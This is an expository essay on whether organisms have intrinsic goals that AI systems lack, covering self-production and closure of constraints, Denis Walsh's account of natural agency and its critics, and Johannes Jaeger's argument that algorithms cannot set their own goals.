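# Do organisms have goals of their own that AI systems lack? Walsh, Jaeger and the argument from self-production

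## Self-production as the source of goals: ideas up to 2015

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by the goal it serves. Modern physicists do without it, because a goal lies in the future and a cause has to come before its effect. Biologists have never fully given it up, and still write that a heart beats in order to move blood. One school of theoretical biologists and philosophers holds that such statements are literally true of organisms. They argue that an organism continually makes and repairs its own parts and boundary, and that its goals arise from this self-production. On their view, today's machines, including computers that run AI systems, have only the goals that something outside them supplied.

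A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient follows much the same rule as a program that searches a map for its highest point. The bacterium keeps its direction while the sugar concentration rises and turns more often when it falls; the program steps to whichever neighbouring point is higher. But the bacterium uses the sugar to rebuild its membrane, its enzymes and the flagella it swims with. If it goes without sugar for long enough it falls apart, whereas the program isn't harmed if it fails to find the highest point.

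On this view, staying alive is an *intrinsic goal* of the bacterium, meaning a goal that arises from a system's own organisation. Finding the summit is a *derived goal*, because something outside the program supplied it, such as a designer, a user or a training process. The distinction concerns where a goal comes from, not how reliably a system pursues it, and the program may well find its summit more often than the bacterium finds sugar.

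### From Kant to precariousness

Kant gave the idea its classic form in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). He wrote that the parts of an organism exist by means of one another. A tree grows leaves and the leaves feed the tree, whereas one wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) read Kant as distinguishing physical systems with no goals, artefacts whose goals come from a designer or user, and organisms with a goal of their own. Kant could not reconcile organisms having their own goals with his view that purposeless laws govern nature.

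In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, defined a goal as the range within which a mechanism holds some variable. By this definition a thermostat has a goal, and so does the body's regulation of its temperature. Mossio and Bich think the definition is too general. It applies equally whether a designer picked the range or the organism's survival fixes it, so it cannot distinguish a derived goal from an intrinsic one.

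The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela turned to self-production in the early 1970s and called it *autopoiesis*. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and the boundary that marks it off as a unit. A cell is the standard example. Maturana and Varela held that autopoietic systems, including cells, have no goals, and that talk of purpose has at most a heuristic use.

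Varela later changed his mind under the influence of the philosopher Hans Jonas. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* dates the change to a 2002 paper by Varela and Andreas Weber. Jonas had pointed out that an organism, unlike a stone, persists only by constantly doing something. He wrote of the organism's metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". This condition is called *precariousness*, meaning that a system ceases to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself.

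In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that precariousness alone can't explain how things go better or worse for an organism. A system that merely keeps itself going either exists or doesn't, so by that standard a starving bacterium is doing as well as a well-fed one until it dies. Di Paolo's answer was that the organism must also register when its state is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act to reverse the change. He called this capacity adaptivity.

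A definition of agency followed in 2009. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the line for it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of its exchanges with the environment.
- *Normativity*: it regulates those exchanges according to a norm that its own organisation generates.

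Gas in a container is not an individual, because only the container sets its boundary. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warming serves the kitten's own norm, but the mother drives the interaction. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement, but the movement isn't governed by any norm. The bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

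Asymmetry turned out to be the awkward one to define. Supplying the energy cannot be the test, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can statistical influence, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it go through nearly the same physics on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore wrote the interaction as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

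Here S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The top two equations are symmetrical. The third is asymmetrical because the agent's own state changes p, some of the conditions in Q, during an interval T. The diver's leg muscles do this at the cliff edge, and after that gravity takes over.

### Constraints and closure

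All of this depends on the notion of a network that maintains itself, which nobody had yet defined precisely enough. For example, water evaporates, forms clouds, rains into rivers and evaporates again, and it was unclear whether this cycle counted as self-production. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complained that the theory of autopoiesis gave no principled way to tell a cell from any other causal loop.

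Their answer starts from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's point that energy does useful work only when something channels it. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, retell his example of a cannon, whose barrel turns an explosion into the flight of a ball. Without the barrel, the explosion would produce only heat and noise. Making the barrel also takes work, which people do. A cell, however, uses the energy it channels to make and repair the structures that channel it.

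Montévil and Mossio call the channels *constraints* and define them exactly. Take a process in which A becomes B. A structure C is a constraint on that process, at a time scale τ, if it meets two conditions:

1. C makes a difference. At scale τ, A turns into B differently under the influence of C than without it.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, at that same scale τ.

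An enzyme is a constraint in this sense because it speeds up a reaction and, although it binds to the reacting molecules, has returned to its original configuration by the end. Blood vessels are constraints too. They carry oxygen close to every cell, where otherwise it would only diffuse, and the flow doesn't change their shape. Sugar is not a constraint on the reactions that burn it, because they use it up. Montévil and Mossio also count the heart's architecture as a constraint. The heart seems to give its own energy to the blood, but they argue that this energy comes from chemicals in the muscle cells. The architecture directs the energy and is still there after the beat.

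Constraints wear out over longer periods, so something has to replace them. A constraint C₁ *depends* on another constraint C₂ if C₂, acting at its own time scale, constrains a process that produces the features C₁ needs to act as a constraint. Enzymes depend in this way on ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, and on messenger RNA, the template that ribosomes read without consuming it. The dependence is *direct* when no later process contributes to the same feature. The number of copies of a protein in a cell therefore depends directly on messenger RNA, but the protein's final shape depends on it only indirectly, because other constraints determine that shape afterwards.

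A set of constraints has *closure of constraints* if each member depends directly on at least one other member and has at least one other member depending on it. The set must also not split into two separately closed sets. In Montévil and Mossio's example of five constraints, C₁ only depends on others and C₅ only supports others, while C₂, C₃ and C₄ do both and form the closed system. Closure does not mean independence, since this system depends on C₅, which is part of its environment.

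A real cell has a vast number of constraints, but a ring of three is enough to show the pattern:

- The machinery of synthesis (enzymes and ribosomes) builds the transport proteins in the membrane. Transport depends on synthesis.
- The membrane and its transport proteins admit some substances and expel others, which keeps the acidity and salt content of the cell's interior within limits. This internal milieu depends on transport.
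- New protein chains fold into working enzymes only in a suitable milieu. Synthesis depends on the milieu.

In the cell, synthesis supports transport, transport supports the milieu, and the milieu supports synthesis. If any one is removed, the other two run down. These constraints form a closed loop, but the cell is still open to matter and energy because nutrients and waste pass through it continuously.

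Such a ring has to mix fast and slow processes. Each constraint stays unchanged at one time scale, while another constraint in the ring rebuilds it at a different one. If every constraint worked more slowly than the one it rebuilds, tracing the ring backwards would lead to ever slower constraints and never return to the start.

The water cycle no longer qualifies. Rain, river and vapour are stages of one material changing form. The slope of the ground and the heat of the sun channel these changes, and the cycle produces neither. Mossio and Bich admit that a river cuts its own bed, but water would go on circulating even if it didn't.

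A candle flame is a harder case because it does much to maintain itself. The philosopher Mark Bickhard observed in 2000 that a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises wax for fuel, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. But the flame makes neither the wax nor the wick. At most it generates one constraint, the overall pattern of burning and airflow, and closure requires each constraint to depend on *another* one in the set. A hurricane is also a single pattern, rotating above warm water that it did not heat. Mossio and Bich add that flames and hurricanes are simple enough to start spontaneously when outside conditions are right.

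### From closure to goals

Mossio and Bich derive goals from this causal description. A closed system exists only because of what it does. Its activity has many effects, but one of them, maintaining the system's own conditions of existence, also explains why the activity occurs at all. They identify that effect with the system's goal. The goal is also a norm, because the system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. Its activity can therefore succeed or fail by a standard that nobody imposed from outside. A knife has no such standard, because its goal is to cut, not to keep itself in existence.

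Self-production also gives an organism's parts their functions. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define a function as a contribution that falls under closure. A heart pumps and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart, so pumping is its function. Whether a heart is defective therefore depends on whether it pumps, not on whether it makes a sound.

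One can accept every causal claim here and still deny that a system's conditions of existence are norms. A cell persists because of its chemistry and disintegrates if its pumps stop. A flame likewise goes out if wax stops vaporising, but nobody says the flame has made a mistake. The fact that a system would end without some activity is different from the claim that it ought to perform that activity, and calling conditions of existence norms seems to add the "ought" by fiat. Maturana and Varela described the closed network and saw no goals in it.

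Mossio and Bich reply that they don't count just any effect as a goal. They attribute a goal to a closed system because it helps to produce the conditions under which its own loop can run, whereas outside conditions determine whether the water cycle can run. This doesn't require the future to act on the past, because closure is a pattern of dependence among constraints and each step in it is ordinary causation. They also point out that the mainstream evolutionary account likewise identifies goals with conditions of existence, since it explains a trait's purpose by the past effects for which natural selection favoured it. That account locates goals in the lineage instead of the individual, and it assumes that organisms can already keep themselves alive.

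That answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the facts about dependence single out pumping over thumping whatever an observer cares about. It answers the charge of fiat less well. Mossio and Bich write that the goal "becomes" the norm, but they give no further argument for this step. Closure provides only a thin norm, on which success means continuing and failure means ceasing. Anything more, such as the claim that continuing matters *to* the bacterium, needs a further premise, which Jonas was willing to supply but which is not part of the definition of closure. Barrett finds a similar ambiguity in how Varela's successors define value and norm.

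The boundary with flames is also less firm than the definition suggests. Researchers disagree about whether a flame constrains itself or merely results from its surroundings. Mossio and Bich say they have elsewhere defended the view that it constrains itself, and they accept that flames would then be minimally teleological. If one self-maintaining constraint is enough for an intrinsic goal, then closure distinguishes the systems whose parts have functions, but simpler systems without closure can have goals too. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, makes a related objection to the whole family of theories, arguing that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up that same reaction, fit the definition of autopoiesis. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, take the stricter view that persistence is not enough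 and that the system has to regenerate its own constraints.

None of these definitions refers to carbon or cells. Barandiaran and colleagues treat life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. Mossio and Bich would attribute intrinsic goals to a non-biological system that achieved closure, though they doubt that anything so complex would fall far outside biology. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a synthetic, non-living system could qualify as an agent if it had closure, norms of viability and the ability to anticipate. An ordinary computer lacks closure because its components do not disintegrate when it is taken apart, as Montévil and Mossio mention in passing.

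The biologist Daniel McShea defines goals without reference to how a system is organised. As Nahas and Sachs describe his theory, behaviour is goal-directed to the degree that a system returns to its course after a disturbance and can reach the same end from different starting points. He explains the bacterium's behaviour by the field of sugar around it. By that measure, the map program may be as goal-directed as the bacterium, regardless of who supplied its goal. Denis Walsh, whose book on organisms as agents appeared in 2015, also begins from behaviour, but he keeps the organism central to his account.

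## Denis Walsh's account of organisms as agents, and the dispute over it

Denis Walsh is a philosopher of biology at the University of Toronto. His book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015) is mainly about evolution, and it discusses goals because he thinks biologists must refer to them to explain how living things became so well adapted.

Walsh criticises the Modern Synthesis, the gene-centred theory that biologists built in the early twentieth century by joining Darwin's natural selection to Mendel's genetics. The philosopher John Dupré explains the criticism in his review of Walsh's *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*. If evolution is change in the frequency of genes, biologists can split it into separate processes. Inheritance is the passing on of genes, novelty comes from random mutation, selection produces adaptation, and development is a black box that turns genes into bodies.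 Walsh calls this splitting *fractionation*. He credits it with much successful science but thinks it leaves the organism with no role in evolution.

Walsh's alternative, *situated Darwinism*, starts from the way bodies adjust themselves. A bigger muscle is of little use without more blood vessels and nerves, and changes in the bones it attaches to. A growing body makes many of these adjustments without any genetic change. If each one had to wait for its own chance mutation, the improvement might never come. Walsh concludes that organisms start and coordinate adaptive change, and that selection is only a statistical summary of their births, deaths and matings. Dupré compares selection to the pressure of a gas, which is nothing beyond the impacts of the molecules.

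### Goals, repertoire and affordances

Walsh therefore needs an account of *natural agency*, an organism's capacity to start actions according to its own norms, which doesn't require thought or intention. He builds it around the *affordance*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that an environment presents to an agent with particular goals and abilities.

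Walsh (2014), in *The Affordance Landscape*, illustrates the idea with two swimmers. A porpoise has a streamlined body and a powerful tail that take advantage of how easily water flows around it. A paramecium is a single cell about a fifth of a millimetre long, and for a creature that small, water is as thick as corn syrup would be for a person. It cannot glide, so it beats bands of tiny hairs to screw itself forward. Both swim in the same water, so nobody could work out what counts as a good way to swim from a description of the water alone.

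The affordance is one of three ideas that Walsh defines in terms of each other:

- A *goal* is a state that a system tends to reach and keep, across a range of conditions, by adjusting what it does.
- A *repertoire* is the range of things the system could do, with a bias towards those that serve its goals.
- *Affordances* are the features of its situation that help or hinder it in using that repertoire to reach its goals.

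A change in an organism's goals, affordances or repertoire brings changes in the other two. Walsh's example of a new repertoire is the human hand. As our ancestors' feet adapted to running, their hands changed too, because hands and feet develop in much the same way. Shorter fingers and stronger thumbs made a precise grip possible, and stones that had always been there became potential tools. Goals also determine what counts as an affordance. Nothing in a statue's surroundings is an opportunity for it, because a statue isn't trying to do anything. Affordances alter goals in turn. *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine essay by the science writer Philip Ball, gives the example of a hare that is looking for food and acquires a new goal, escape, when a fox appears. Escape is an *instrumental goal*, one the hare pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal, staying alive.

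The swimming example is limited evidence that organisms have goals, because a pebble and a grain of dust also sink through water differently, and neither has goals. Physicists describe the effect of size with a single quantity, the Reynolds number, and Walsh admits that the standard theory could include it. But he says the theory would still leave out purpose, so his case depends on whether goals explain anything.

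### Why a goal can explain

Walsh had argued in *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) that they do, and he returned to the subject in *Natural purposes* (2015), a chapter of the book. In his view, a scientific explanation needs an *invariance relation*, meaning that one thing varies reliably with another, and a description that makes the relation intelligible. In a mechanical explanation, the effect varies with the mechanism, and the description shows how the mechanism produces the effect. In an explanation by goals, the means vary with the goal, and the description shows how the means lead to it.

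The philosopher Fermín Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, spells out the relation. Suppose that a system S does M in order to reach a goal G. Then, other things being equal, two statements are true:

1. If reaching G had required M* instead of M, S would have done M*.
2. If S had had a different goal G*, and G* had required M*, S would have done M*.

A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left because the gazelle has jumped left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right. The cheetah's nerves and muscles explain how it turned, but its possible turns are alike in leading to the gazelle. An experimenter can test this by keeping the goal fixed, changing the circumstances, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the goal requires.

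Explaining the cheetah's behavior by its goal does not require a future event to act on the present. The explanation works even if the cheetah never catches the gazelle, because it concerns what the cheetah would have done in other circumstances. Walsh also accepts that every turn the cheetah makes has a complete mechanical explanation. He holds that the two explanations are independent and that replacing either with the other loses something. This contradicts the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's principle that nothing can have two complete and independent explanations.

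One can object that a good enough mechanical model of the cheetah would support the same what-if statements. If the gazelle were on the right in the model, the simulated cheetah would turn right. But the model lacks generality, since an amoeba hunting paramecia shows the same pattern with quite different machinery. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find that explanations by goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, though they risk leaving things out. That makes goals useful, but Walsh wants to show more than that. Fulda defends the stronger claim by comparing goals with viscosity. Honey and milk consist of different molecules, yet physicists explain how both flow by their viscosity, without following the molecules, and nobody concludes from this that viscosity is unreal.

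### What a system does and how it is built

Walsh starts from what a system does in its surroundings and treats its interior as a black box, whereas theorists of self-production, who ground goals in closure of constraints, start from how the system is built.

The book does mention self-production. In another review, *Forces, Friction and Fractionation*, Buskell and Currie quote its description of an organism as a "self-regulating, self-forming system" and note a brief discussion of autopoiesis. But the definition of a goal they quote is "a state that a goal-directed process tends to attain and maintain", which does not require the system to make its own parts. Later, in 2024, Walsh wrote a paper with Johannes Jaeger, who does begin from self-production.

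Fulda thinks that self-production gives the wrong standard of success. An animal that misses an insect has failed at something, but it usually survives. If the only norm is to continue existing, the miss doesn't count as a failure. Di Paolo's adaptivity, which lets an organism register that it is getting closer to its limits, partly solves this problem. Fulda also objects that we can know what keeps a system going without knowing what it would have done if its usual method had been blocked.

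Walsh's account has the opposite weakness, as a guided missile illustrates. The missile turns when its target turns, and would have turned the other way if the target had, so both what-if statements are true of it. Fulda says that the missile's goal is derived because designers supplied it, but the statements contain no information about designers. He calls the bacterium's goals intrinsic because they belong to the way it behaves in its environment as a whole, yet the same seems true of the missile's pursuit. Behaviour can show that a system has a goal and how reliably it pursues it, but not where the goal came from.

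Fulda proposes combining the two accounts, so that behaviour defines agency and closure of constraints explains how living things achieve it, much as molecules explain a fluid's viscosity. This definition doesn't exclude the missile, because it no longer requires closure. Auguste Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, also builds on Walsh's account and grants that it may not specify well enough which systems it applies to. He proposes that an agent pursues a whole way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over a life cycle. A missile with one target doesn't do this. But this criterion separates rich sets of goals from poor ones, and a designer could presumably give a machine a rich set.

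### How the book's reviewers responded

Dupré was sympathetic to the book but not yet convinced of all its central claims. He found its criticism of gene-centred theory compelling and added his own argument against the idea that selection causes adaptation. Selection can only sort traits that already exist, he argued, so something else must have produced the adapted ones. He also wanted more on epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence, and thought that organisms as Walsh describes them are more like processes than things.

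Buskell and Currie had more basic doubts. Walsh argues that genes, bodies and environments are so entangled that we generally can't assign a particular effect to one of them, and that only the whole organism brings them together. The reviewers reply that causes can interact heavily and still be separable. They also ask why the organism should be the right unit. An ant colony regulates and forms itself, and a community of predators and prey can keep its mix of species stable, so both may fit the book's definition. Closure of constraints at least provides a criterion for where one system ends.

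Buskell and Currie also argue that Walsh describes how organisms regulate themselves now but, unlike orthodox Darwinians, doesn't explain how they came to do so. Moose have flexible lips that let them pick out tender shoots. Walsh can say that the lips serve the moose's goals. An orthodox Darwinian can agree and also explain how moose came to have such lips and goals, through ancestors that fed better and left more young. Buskell and Currie suggest reading situated Darwinism as a way of organising research. It would, for example, group immune systems, migration and robust development together because they all protect the organism against disturbance.

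### A new name or an unexplained power

*Biological agency* (2025), by the philosopher and biologist James DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne, is much harsher. It criticizes a wider group of authors, and in particular a 2022 paper that Walsh wrote with the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that if goal-directedness means that organisms behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce, it is adaptation under a new name, and natural selection and feedback mechanisms already explain it. If it means more than that, they argue, it is a power of the whole organism that no experiment can isolate, because nobody can disturb a whole organism without disturbing its parts.

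Their example is a healing wound. Biologists explain healing by clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. Adding that the organism has the goal of healing does not help anyone predict when a wound will fail to close.

DiFrisco and Gawne also deny that behaviour reveals goals. Animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but death isn't their goal. Walsh's what-if test can rule out death as a goal, since an animal that is safe from predators and disease doesn't look for another way to die.

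Sultan, Moczek and Walsh define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or keeps by making adaptive responses, but the word "adaptive" raises another problem. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that only a count of offspring can show whether this behaviour is adaptive, which brings natural selection back into the account. If "adaptive" just means "useful for the goal", the definition is circular. Fulda accepts this circularity and says that basic terms in physics define each other too. In practice, the what-if test does not need the word. A male that changes course whenever the female does is trying to reach her, whether or not reaching her is good for him.

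Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses the critics of a category error. He says they treat agency as a rival to mechanical and evolutionary explanations, when it is a phenomenon that can be explained in those ways, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't let us predict which way a particular hare will turn, or whether a well-fed fox will bother to run. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how animals weigh factors like hunger, danger and terrain.

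Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal. She regards agency as a physical outcome of natural processes, with nothing "spooky" about it, and considers its presence in organisms a testable hypothesis. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defines agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, and doubts that any fixed list of criteria will separate agents from everything else. He agreed that what biologists gain from the concept is "a really key question", and thinks it still needs a proper scientific theory.

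These replies answer the charge of mysticism, which didn't fit Walsh well anyway, since he had granted in 2012 that mechanical explanations are complete. They are less effective against the charge of redundancy. Ball defends agency as something for biologists to explain, and DiFrisco and Gawne agree that goal-directed behaviour needs explaining. But Walsh's account requires goals themselves to explain something. Ball lists questions that a theory of agency might answer, but he doesn't name any discovery that biologists have made because of one. On self-production, DiFrisco and Gawne accept that the parts of a cell depend on each other and keep the cell going, but they see no need to call this agency.

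The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were. People in this dispute tend to conflate the two. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha gives the example of female rats that kill their malformed young. Biologists may say that the mother knows these young won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This description can guide research even if the rat has no such thoughts. Okasha told Quanta that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy word for flexible behaviour.

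If organisms only behave as if they had goals, what-if statements and predictions about them remain true, but the goals are not the organisms' own. An observer can also treat a missile as if it wanted to hit its target, and a bacterium's goal would then be no more its own than the missile's. The distinction between intrinsic and derived goals depends on organisms being real agents, which their behaviour doesn't prove.

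### Did natural selection supply the goals?

Evolution poses a more direct challenge to the contrast between organisms and AI systems. A bacterium looks for sugar because it inherited the machinery for doing so from ancestors that reproduced more than their rivals, not because it chose to. DiFrisco and Gawne say that goal-directedness is a product of selection, and Ball agrees that "evolution introduces goals". If a goal is derived when something outside the system supplied it, the bacterium's goal looks derived too.

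A common answer is that a knife is for cutting because somebody wants things cut, whereas selection has no purposes and so can't pass any on. But a training process has no purposes either, and the goals it supplies still count as derived. One could reply that the people who set up the training had purposes. However, a purpose in a goal's history doesn't settle whose goal it is. People bred sheepdogs for herding, yet it would be odd to say that the urge to herd belongs to the shepherd and not to the dog.

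Walsh could answer that selection is a statistical summary and therefore can't supply anything. But the births and deaths it summarises had real effects. On his view, the goal would then come from the bacterium's ancestors and their surroundings, which are still external to the bacterium alive today.

A better answer separates how a system came to have a goal from what makes it a goal now. Fulda does this when he treats purposiveness and natural selection as independent topics. An exact copy of a bacterium that came together by chance a minute ago would have no ancestors, so it would not be a product of selection, but it would still swim towards sugar and fall apart if it found none. If self-production grounds goals, staying alive is already a goal for this copy. Selection would then explain why such systems are so common and so good at surviving, but not why survival is a goal for them.

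If history is irrelevant for the bacterium, it must be irrelevant for machines too, so a machine's goal isn't derived merely because a designer or a training process put it there. The difference between the bacterium and the missile must lie in how they are organised now, and only the bacterium is precarious. Walsh's behavioural account doesn't include this difference, so he can give this answer only by using the theory of self-production.

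The answer also works better for the goal of staying alive than for an organism's other goals. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, but selection probably favoured the behaviour for a benefit that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. This counts against DiFrisco and Gawne, because an experiment can distinguish the goal from the selected benefit. But the plankton have this goal because selection made constant light a stand-in for safety, not because constant light itself keeps them alive.

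The *Antechinus* male is an even harder case, because mating kills him. His self-maintenance therefore cannot explain why mating is his goal, but his ancestors' success in leaving offspring easily can. A defender could reply that the self-maintaining system is the whole lineage, which mating does keep going. But then the goal belongs primarily to the lineage, and the individual male gets it from the lineage.

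## The argument that algorithms cannot set their own goals, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024 the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger and several co-authors used the theory of self-production to argue that no algorithm on an ordinary computer can have intrinsic goals. They also argued that this lack limits what AI systems can do.

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) started from a list of seven abilities that make up general intelligence. They argued that formal logic can capture reasoning, learning and inference, but that no one has managed to capture the other four: common sense, coping with ambiguity, finding new ways to represent what one knows, and setting one's own goals.

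Roli and his co-authors use the many uses of objects as their main example. A screwdriver turns screws, but it also opens paint tins and wedges doors. Each use is an affordance. They argue that nobody can list all the uses in advance, and that algorithms therefore can't handle them. This doesn't follow as it stands, because a person who opens a tin with a screwdriver has no complete list either. Finding one more use only takes some way of trying things and noticing what works. But the person does want to open the tin. They think a system must want something to have a goal, and that "one must have needs to want something".

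### Three differences between organisms and algorithms

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023, revised 2024) based the case on three differences between organisms and AI systems: self-production, embodiment and the kind of world a system lives in.

Like the earlier theorists of self-production, Jaeger holds that a precarious system has the intrinsic goal of staying alive. A program isn't precarious, because it can be stored, or erased and reloaded, and still run as well as before. People supply its target function, the quantity it is supposed to maximise or minimise. Jaeger grants that programs can choose between tasks without human help, and that modern training specifies a target only indirectly. But he thinks that even the most capable language model is still doing the job its designers gave it, completing text.

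Jaeger uses "embodiment" to mean that an organism senses and acts on the world through parts it made itself, not only that it has a body. Engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run any program, but a cell has no such separation. Its DNA specifies the order of amino acids in a protein, but the protein's folded shape also depends on conditions inside the cell. Some of the folded proteins are the enzymes that read the DNA, as if the tape in a cassette player helped to build the playback head. A robot's program, by contrast, depends on sensors and motors that somebody else attached.

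The third difference uses a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a *small world*, such as chess, every problem is already well defined, with a starting state, a target state and a search space (the set of possible routes between them). In a *large world*, most problems aren't well defined, because information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading. Jaeger puts every organism in a large world and every algorithm in a small one, since an algorithm's code, data format and target are all explicit.

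A program can be precise even when its subject matter is not. A spam filter computes with exact numbers, though nobody has a precise definition of a fraudulent email. Jaeger could reply that the filter's actual problem is to match labels that people attached to old emails, which is well defined. But then the filter's world is small because people set its target, which repeats the point about self-production. Embodiment is also largely a matter of whether a system makes its own parts.

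### The relevance argument

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, tried to get more out of the contrast between worlds. Denis Walsh was one of the authors, and so was the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who had developed the idea of *relevance realization* to explain human thinking. It means picking out which features of a situation matter, before any well-defined problem exists to be solved. The 2024 paper extends it to all organisms, including bacteria. The argument runs as follows:

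1. To solve a problem, an algorithm needs a search space.
2. A large world has indefinitely many features, so something has to select the ones that define the search space.
3. Relevant features have no property in common across all situations, so no general formula can select them.
4. If an algorithm does the selecting, that is another problem, and it needs a search space of its own.
5. Something has to select the features that define this new search space, and so on without end.
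6. Organisms do manage to pick out what is relevant. Whatever they are doing, it can't be wholly algorithmic.

Trying everything would take too long. If 50 features of a situation might matter, there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets of them, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that checked a million subsets a second would need almost 36 years, and each additional feature would double the time.

Programmers avoid such searches by using heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore most of the possibilities. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a heuristic helps only when something has already recognised the kind of situation. They say that giving a program several ways of framing a problem and a rule for switching between them doesn't help either, because the result is just one bigger frame. And in a large world, nobody could write down the 50 candidates to begin with.

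### Could training settle what is relevant?

A bacterium also has to escape the regress, and it can't do so by thinking. Jaeger and colleagues say it doesn't need to work out what matters because its responses are habits that evolved over countless generations of trial and error. The paper counts this as a basic form of relevance realization.

This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the argument because the regress then applies only to a system that must decide what is relevant by first solving another well-defined problem. A process that never starts from a list of candidates, such as natural selection, can avoid the regress.

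Training looks like another. Suppose a neural network learns to identify birds from labelled photographs. Nobody tells it that beaks matter, and it doesn't work through 10¹⁵ subsets of features. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the useful features have the most influence on its output. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, made a similar point in response to the 2022 paper's claim that an AI system's actions don't come from the history of its internal organisation. The commenter replied that a language model's weights are exactly such a history.

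Jaeger and colleagues discuss learning algorithms, mostly in footnotes. They accept that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, involves assessing outcomes. They object that somebody else supplies the target and that the program has no motivation of its own. In a Brain Inspired podcast interview, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger gave the same reason for treating the bacterium differently. He said that only a thing that "has to invest work to stay in existence" can tell good from bad.

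So the bacterium differs from the network in its precariousness, not in how it escapes the regress, and the theory of self-production already included precariousness. Someone who accepts that theory can conclude that the network has no intrinsic goals without considering relevance, while someone who rejects it will see two systems that both got their sense of relevance from a long process of trial and error. Relevance realization therefore adds no independent support as an argument about where goals come from.

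It might still show something about novelty, since a network can't respond to a feature that never reaches its inputs. But a bacterium can't respond to a chemical that none of its receptors detect, and according to the 2024 paper, bacteria can develop new predictive models only through natural selection. A lineage of bacteria may eventually evolve a new receptor, whereas an engineer has to fit a robot with a new sensor, which is a real difference but again one of who makes the parts.

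Theories of self-production may face a regress of their own. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, discuss Di Paolo's adaptivity, which requires an organism to evaluate its own state. Evaluating a state means changing something in the body. If that change has to be meaningful to the organism, it seems to need another evaluation, which requires another change. If the change doesn't have to be meaningful, the organism's evaluations could be as mechanical as a computer's.

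### Rosen's closed loop

Jaeger and his co-authors also draw on a mathematical argument by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who developed it from the 1950s and set it out fully in his book *Life Itself* (1991). Rosen borrowed two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. The *material cause* of a product is what it is made from, and the *efficient cause* is what makes it. When an enzyme breaks down sugar, the sugar is the material cause of the products and the enzyme is the efficient cause. A system is *closed to efficient causation* if other parts of the same system make each of its efficient causes. The idea is close to closure of constraints. In symbols, Rosen's simplest system is

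f(a) = b
Φ(b) = f
β(f) = Φ

Here f is metabolism, which turns food a into products b. Enzymes wear out, so a repair process Φ uses those products to rebuild f. But Φ wears out too, so a third process β has to rebuild Φ. This would seem to require an endless series of repair processes. Rosen showed that, under certain mathematical conditions, the products b can do the work of β, so nothing outside the system has to make or rebuild any of these processes.

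Rosen claimed that no algorithm can capture such a system completely. He argued that if every model of a system can run on a computer, it must be possible to divide the system into its smallest parts, describe each one separately, and reassemble the whole from the descriptions. A loop in which each maker depends on the others cannot be divided this way. An organism must therefore have at least one model that no computer can run, though a computer could still approximate much of what the organism does.

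The biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr refined the scheme in 2021 and matched it to a real cell. His loop consists of the cell's synthesis, transport and internal milieu. He calls it a *fabrication-assembly system*, because a cell has to make its components and the components have to fold and fit together. Hofmeyr also added Aristotle's *formal cause*, whatever gives each maker its particular form, such as the gene that specifies an enzyme. A cell's loop is closed to efficient causes but open to formal ones. A mutation can therefore change an enzyme without breaking the loop, which allows the cell's descendants to evolve.

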